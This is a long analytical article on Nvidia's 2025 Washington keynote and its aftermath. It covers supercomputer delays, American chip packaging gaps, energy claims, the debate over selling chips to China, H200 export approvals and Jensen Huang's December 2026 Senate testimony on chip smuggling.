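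*AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported on 20 November that Lux was live as the first Genesis Mission supercomputer. If Lux was the first, Equinox missed its date by well over four months. Lux was also late. AMD (2025) had promised to deploy it in early 2026, but by July AMD expected the first funded projects to start in October. Lux is smaller than Equinox, with just over 4,000 GPUs, so its earlier start is weak evidence of which company builds faster.

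Solstice still has no public delivery date, and the change of chip suggests that it was at an early stage. Rubin was about a year from production when Huang announced Solstice. Waiting for Rubin gives researchers a faster machine, but it means that the largest of the seven could not have been running by the end of 2026.

The Los Alamos machines appear to be on schedule. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, wrote in July that a first server with Nvidia's new Vera processor would arrive that summer for testing. It expects full deployment of Mission and Vision in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026).

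### How much of a Blackwell is American

Huang also said in October 2025 that Blackwell was in "full production" in Arizona. The claim concerned the silicon, which a factory must package with memory before another factory can build it into a computer.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips on thin discs called wafers. Its plant near Phoenix produced its first Blackwell wafer in the same month as the speech, so "full production" was premature if it meant large volumes. By July 2026 the plant was making Blackwell wafers in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. Later that month, Saleem (2026) reported the first Arizona silicon for the GB300, the upgraded Blackwell, in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. TSMC planned to start equipping a second Arizona plant in the last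 quarter of 2026 and a third in September 2027, as Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

All of the memory was made outside the United States, and it still is. Each Blackwell package has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory chips, which let the GPU fetch data quickly. SK hynix and Samsung make these in South Korea, and Micron makes them in Taiwan and Japan. SK hynix began work in April 2026 on a plant in Indiana that will package memory, but it does not expect mass production before the second half of 2028.

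Packaging is the largest gap. TSMC mounts Blackwell's two GPUs and eight memory stacks side by side on a slice of silicon with very fine wiring, a process it calls CoWoS. At the time of the speech, all of its CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, as I-Connect007 pointed out, so every data-center Blackwell made in Arizona had to go there for packaging. Tom's Hardware argued that this raised the cost and made the American wafers mostly symbolic. That was a little harsh, since advanced wafers are very difficult to make and the United States could not have produced these a few years earlier. But without the ability to package them, the country would still have no usable Blackwells if it lost access to Taiwan.

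The trip to Taiwan was still necessary in July 2026. Taiwan's Central News Agency, in *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026), cited a New York Times finding that American dependence on the island had grown, because advanced packaging now accounts for so much of an AI chip's performance and TSMC does nearly all of it.

Companies have since invested heavily in closing the gap. The American packaging company Amkor broke ground on a $7 billion site in Peoria, Arizona, in October 2025. TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to buy packaging there, and in July Nvidia agreed to pay $1.5 billion in advance for the expansion, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Commits $1.5B to Expand Amkor's U.S. Advanced Packaging*. Amkor plans to start production in early 2028, and TSMC wants its own Arizona packaging plant running before 2029. Tom's Hardware concluded that by then newer chips will have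 replaced the whole Blackwell family and probably the first Rubin chips. On that schedule, the GPUs in Solstice will probably have gone through Taiwan for packaging too.

Final assembly has moved fastest. When Huang spoke, Nvidia's big Texas factories were still only planned. In July 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron opened a plant in Fort Worth that makes GB300 "superchips", boards that combine GPUs with an ordinary processor. Nvidia wrote that the plant had created more than 500 jobs and was expected to reach 1,000 by the end of the year. Foxconn, another Taiwanese company, will build nearly 500 Rubin racks a month in Houston, according to *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy* (Takahashi, 2026). At Huang's figure of 8,000 racks per gigawatt, that would fill a one-gigawatt site in about 16 months.

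Assembly also accounts for most of Nvidia's promise to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. That figure is separate from the $500 billion sales forecast. Tom's Hardware noted that it measures the value of the finished equipment, not investment in factories. A rack assembled in Texas therefore adds its full price to the total, even though much of that price pays for work done in Taiwan and South Korea.

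In a press release on 1 December 2026, Nvidia wrote that projected data center investment "could support" more than 300,000 American manufacturing jobs, but in the summary it wrote that its suppliers were already "contributing to" that many. The estimate covers all American data center investment. In the summer, Nvidia had cited about 100,000 jobs for the equipment attributable to it. Nvidia's *Building in America, for America* explains in a footnote that the consultancy Public First produced this smaller figure, using standard multipliers to estimate how many jobs a given amount of spending supports. This method does not count actual workers or show how many of them would otherwise have had other jobs.

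### The credit for energy

Huang credited Trump's energy policy with saving the industry from trouble. That is hard to accept for the data centers running in October 2025, because Trump had been in office for nine months and power plants and transmission lines usually take years to build. Those data centers ran mostly on capacity that he had inherited. Faster permits and support for new power generation could matter much more to the gigawatt sites that Huang wants next.

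Wright considered the problem unsolved. Appearing with Buck in May 2026, he said that over 20 years the United States had tripled its oil production and doubled its natural gas production but had barely increased its electricity output. He warned that if the country did not fix its grid, "we're going to slow down AI". He was promoting gas, coal and nuclear power, and said three small reactors would "go critical" by 4 July. A reactor goes critical when its chain reaction sustains itself. This is an important test, but a critical reactor is not necessarily supplying the grid.

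Wright also said that building data centers and power plants would lower the price of electricity. This can happen because much of the cost of a grid is fixed, and a large new customer helps pay for it. But if demand grows faster than supply, customers bid against one another and prices rise. Wright himself said that output had been nearly flat for two decades, which makes that a real danger, and Nvidia's report of the event includes no price data to support his view.

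More efficient chips will not necessarily reduce demand for power. Buck said that Blackwell does 25 times as much work per watt as Hopper, about three times the gain SemiAnalysis had measured at a moderate speed. But by Huang's reasoning, an owner uses the savings to make more tokens, and the site still draws its full gigawatt. Flexible demand is more promising. In December 2026 Nvidia again promoted software that lets a data center adjust its power use to grid conditions. A site that can cut back during the few hours of peak demand needs less new generating capacity, if its customers can wait for their tokens.

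### Nokia and 6G

Huang presented the Nokia partnership as a way to bring American technology back into mobile networks, where foreign companies make most of the equipment. Nvidia agreed to invest $1 billion in Nokia, which would build its base stations around Nvidia's computers. A base station turns radio signals into data, traditionally with chips designed only for that job. If a GPU does this work in software, the operator can improve the network with an update and use spare capacity to run AI for nearby phones, cameras or robots. The operator would have to use that capacity often enough to justify the GPU's cost and power consumption.

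This is American technology only in a limited sense, since Nvidia supplies the computing platform but Nokia, a Finnish company, still sells the network. Working with Nokia may be the most practical way for the United States to enter the market, because it has no large equipment maker of its own to compete with Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei.

Progress after a year was modest. At the December 2026 conference, Nvidia described work with Nokia, T-Mobile and the entertainment company AEG on using its wireless platform at live events. It also announced an investment with Northeastern University in Colosseum 2.0, a planned facility where, according to Nvidia, researchers will simulate 6G technology and test it on live networks. These are trials and research tools, as one would expect while 6G is still in development.

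## The race with China and the response to the speech

Huang's keynote was indirect about China, and he did not name the country when he discussed wireless networks or open models. When he announced the Nokia deal, he complained that wireless networks run largely on "foreign technologies" and said that this "has to stop". The opening film, which called AI an "Apollo moment", described a competition with an unnamed rival that would test the United States as nothing had since the start of the space age. Huang said the country has excellent proprietary models but must also lead in open ones, because startups and researchers depend on them. He claimed that Nvidia was already the largest contributor, with 23 models on public leaderboards, according to *NVIDIA at GTC October*.

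In the keynote, Huang discussed the dangers of AI mainly in terms of hacking. He warned of "bad AIs" that would make cyberattacks worse, and proposed countering them with defensive AI agents that Nvidia would build with the security company CrowdStrike.

### The argument at the briefing

Huang made the full argument to reporters the same day. He said the United States is well ahead but "we can lose this race", Axios reported. He said a country wins when the rest of the world builds on its technology, and he wanted American policy to aim for 80% of the global AI market. He argued that developers largely decide the outcome, because they write software for particular chips and other people build on that software. Many of these developers are Chinese, and if they can't buy American chips, they will learn to work with Chinese ones. A policy that loses half of the world's AI developers "hurts America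 more than it hurts them", Gizmodo quoted him as saying. He added that China produces a great deal of open-source software, and that if the United States withdrew from China, it would be "ill-prepared" when that software spread.

The word "half" is misleading here. Huang told the same reporters that 50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that a significant number of them work in American labs. Export controls do not cut off the researchers in American labs from Nvidia's chips, so a ban affects only the developers working in China, who must be fewer than half of the world's total.

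Huang departed most clearly from Trump's program on immigration. He said it was "extremely important" that immigrants like himself still want to study and build careers in the United States. Axios noted that the administration was making this harder for skilled workers.

Huang also wanted America to adopt AI more aggressively than any other country. Gizmodo reported that he told reporters "we can't regulate our way out of this" and can't "fear-monger" a way out either. His argument is about speed and doesn't settle whether any particular danger is real. Calling a warning fear-mongering assumes that it is exaggerated, which is the point in dispute.

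### The case against selling

The chip at issue that week was the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell that Nvidia planned for China. Three days before the keynote, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, had published a detailed case against selling it, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). According to the reported specifications, the B30A would have half the performance of the B300, Nvidia's flagship, at about half the price. IFP argued that a Chinese lab could therefore match an American cluster by linking twice as many chips for about 20% more money, an extra cost the Chinese government could easily cover. The B30A would also be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20.

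IFP expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, and Chinese companies about 167,000. It assumed that American buyers would get three-quarters of whatever the American companies did not sell to China. Dividing one country's share by the other's gives the American lead in new computing power:

| Scenario for 2026 | American lead over China |
|---|---|
| Full ban, no smuggling | 31 times |
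| Full ban, but smugglers divert 4% of American chips | 11 to 12 times |
| Nvidia alone sells to China, at its share before the 2022 controls | About 4 times |
| All American chip companies sell aggressively | China leads by 1.1 times |

These figures cover one year's new chips. IFP put the existing American lead in AI supercomputers at about five times, so even a full ban would widen it only gradually. The last scenario is unlikely, because companies such as Google and Amazon generally rent out their AI chips instead of selling them. But in the second, smuggling just one chip in 25 would cut the lead in new chips by more than 60%.

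Huang had called it "clearly wrong" to assume that China could not make its own AI chips. IFP answered that China could not make many. Five analysts' estimates put the 2025 output of Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, at 1–4% of American production. Controls on chipmaking equipment limited its supply of processors and high-bandwidth memory, and an estimated 5–20% of its AI chips were usable. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher at the RAND think tank, said in Domino Theory's *Why Nvidia’s B30A Could Destroy the U.S.’s AI Advantage* that exporting the B30A would be a "drastic and unprecedented weakening" of the controls.

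On the eve of the Trump–Xi meeting, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disputed Huang's argument on its own terms in *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China*. He argued that customers become much more attached to an AI model than to the chip it runs on. With plenty of Nvidia chips, Chinese companies could offer models such as DeepSeek and Qwen around the world, then move those customers onto Huawei chips once there were enough of them. He also argued that Beijing would support Huawei as much as it could, whatever Washington did. If China caught up, he feared, both countries would show "extreme haste and recklessness" in building AI more capable than people.

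Some of his readers objected. One wanted America to win by making better products, without "kneecapping the competition", and another feared a repeat of the oil embargo that preceded Japan's entry into the Second World War. A reader commenting on the copy of *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* on the forum LessWrong rejected the race itself, arguing that anyone who wants their own side to have AI first is in the wrong. Huang and most of his critics in Washington took it for granted that America should win, so they never considered that objection.

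Republican Senator Jim Banks was promoting the GAIN AI Act, which would give American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. Mowshowitz noted that Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill.

### Nvidia's replies

Huang answered some of this when he visited the Capitol on 3 December 2025. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) quoted him as supporting export controls and saying that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". But he said the restrictions had not slowed China down, and that Nvidia could not offer China degraded chips because "they won't accept that".

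These positions are hard to combine. If China will buy only competitive chips, America's lead has to be small. And when factories are full, making a chip for China uses capacity that could have made one for an American customer.

Other supporters of sales accepted a larger gap. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in July 2025 that the United States should keep its best chips but compete with Huawei by selling the H20, which he called a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). An opponent of sales, writing in the Washington Examiner, summarized two further arguments for them, that Chinese chips are already as good as American ones and that China must stay "addicted" to American technology. These arguments are hard to reconcile, since a country with equally good chips of its own has little reason to depend on American ones.

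Part of the dispute is factual. The 2025 estimates of Huawei's output favor the critics. It will take longer to learn whether controls drive Chinese developers away from Nvidia. IFP wrote that Chinese companies still trained their models overwhelmingly on American chips after three years of controls. Huang can call this the dependence he wants to preserve, and his critics can reply that the controls had not yet destroyed it.

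The remaining disagreement is a matter of judgement. Huang measures the race by market share and his critics by computing power, so the same sale can count as a gain to him and a loss to them. Huang would also accept a smaller lead now in return for influence later, which makes little sense to anyone who, like Mowshowitz, thinks the next few years could be decisive.

### How the press read the praise for Trump

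Much of the coverage was about how Huang behaved toward the president. Quartz called the conference "a declaration of fealty" and reported that when Huang praised the ballroom project, only Nvidia's media staff clapped. Axios said that Huang's vision "aligned closely with Trump's agenda" and that Nvidia had been rewarded for the relationship, for example with approval to export chips to China. NOTUS led with the ballroom gift and reported that donors might have their names engraved inside the White House.

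Some of the quotations do not match the transcript. Quartz wrote that the first word of the keynote was "America", but Huang's first words were "Washington DC", and "America" came in his third sentence. Quartz also attributed "Every leap, America led" to Huang, but the transcript gives the line to the film's narrator. In *Nvidia GTC*, Combs quotes Huang as opening with "It's difficult not to be sentimental about America after watching that video", which is a paraphrase at best. These errors make the keynote sound a little more like a rally than it was. They don't undermine Quartz's reading, because most of its evidence came from the briefing, where Huang said he had come "to be in service of the president".

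Combs quoted Huang's explanation: "He's our President and we want him to be successful so America can win." The best evidence that this was ordinary advocacy is a remark in NOTUS that Huang had also argued, without success, for sales to China under the previous administration. He therefore did not adopt his position on China to please Trump.

It is harder to say whether Nvidia gained anything from the praise and the money. Huang confirmed to senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had given $25 million for the ballroom. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) noted that the gift came a couple of months before the administration allowed sales of a stronger chip to China. The timing looks bad, but the decision also followed months of open lobbying and a summit with Xi.

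### From the summit to the H200

On his way to South Korea, Trump called Blackwell chips "super-duper" and said he might discuss them with Xi. Their meeting on 30 October led to no sales. The critics had worried most about the B30A, and the administration then blocked its sale to China, according to Lowyat.NET's *US Reportedly Blocks NVIDIA B30A AI Chip Sales To China*.

On 8 December, five days after seeing Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. That morning, federal prosecutors in Texas had announced that they had intercepted $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The H200, a Hopper chip, was older than Blackwell, but it met Huang's condition because it had not been degraded for China.

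In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider applications to export the chips to China case by case. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to enter the United States and incur a 25% tariff before being shipped to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A tariff on imports avoids, at least in form, the constitutional ban on export taxes, which had raised doubts about the legality of the earlier 15% arrangement.

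Washington approved about ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July he told a House committee that few chips had shipped and called the number "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

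By the autumn, the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In raw processing power, 600,000 H200s equal roughly 150,000 B300s, close to the total IFP had expected China to produce in 2026.

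IFP had predicted that Chinese restrictions would be short-lived, and Mowshowitz had thought it highly unlikely that China would refuse nearly state-of-the-art chips. Both were writing about the B30A, which is about twice as powerful as the H200, so China's resistance to the H200 does not quite refute them. It is a more serious problem for Huang, because his plan requires China to accept a dependence that its government is trying to end, and the offer of an undegraded chip did not change that. In April 2026 he was still calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

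Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

The administration had tightened its own rules a day earlier. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been renting them in data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia,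 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump's officials had scrapped eighteen months earlier, also restricted sales to third countries, but it covered far more of them.

### The smuggling testimony

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, the same week as Nvidia's next Washington GTC, as Bell (2026) noted in *Jensen Huang testimony*. He told the senators that he "regretfully" believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He and Nvidia had long denied that the company's most advanced chips were reaching China this way, and NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described the statement as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

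Many of the questions were about Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. When Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of misleading the public about diversion, he replied, "It was not a lie" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

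His evidence for that belief was limited. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) transcribes his exchange with Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat. Huang said Nvidia had compared the equipment in Megaspeed's data centers with its shipping records and found nothing to support the claims. But he also said the company was only now learning about Megaspeed's affiliates, from media reports. Checking one company's data centers can't show what its affiliates did with their chips. Van Hollen also asked why Nvidia had supplied Megaspeed when American companies wanted more chips. Huang answered that America is a large part of the world's computing market but not all of it, which is hard to reconcile with "the most and first".

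Smuggling affects both sides of the argument over sales. It shows that Chinese buyers want Nvidia's chips enough to break the law for them, as one would expect if computing power is their bottleneck. But the full ban in IFP's first scenario could not be achieved without much better enforcement. Huang said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a system to help detect smuggling, and had created new compliance posts, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

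In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang still argued, as he had in 2025, that the world should build its AI on American technology. He put more weight on America getting the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country. He also wrote that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. That is hard to believe, because he spent the October 2025 briefing explaining how chip sales would decide a contest between the United States and China.

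Senators of both parties were also skeptical. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Democrat Catherine Cortez Masto asked whether Huang's ignorance of his own company was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Republican Pete Ricketts wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that the committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issues the export licenses, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
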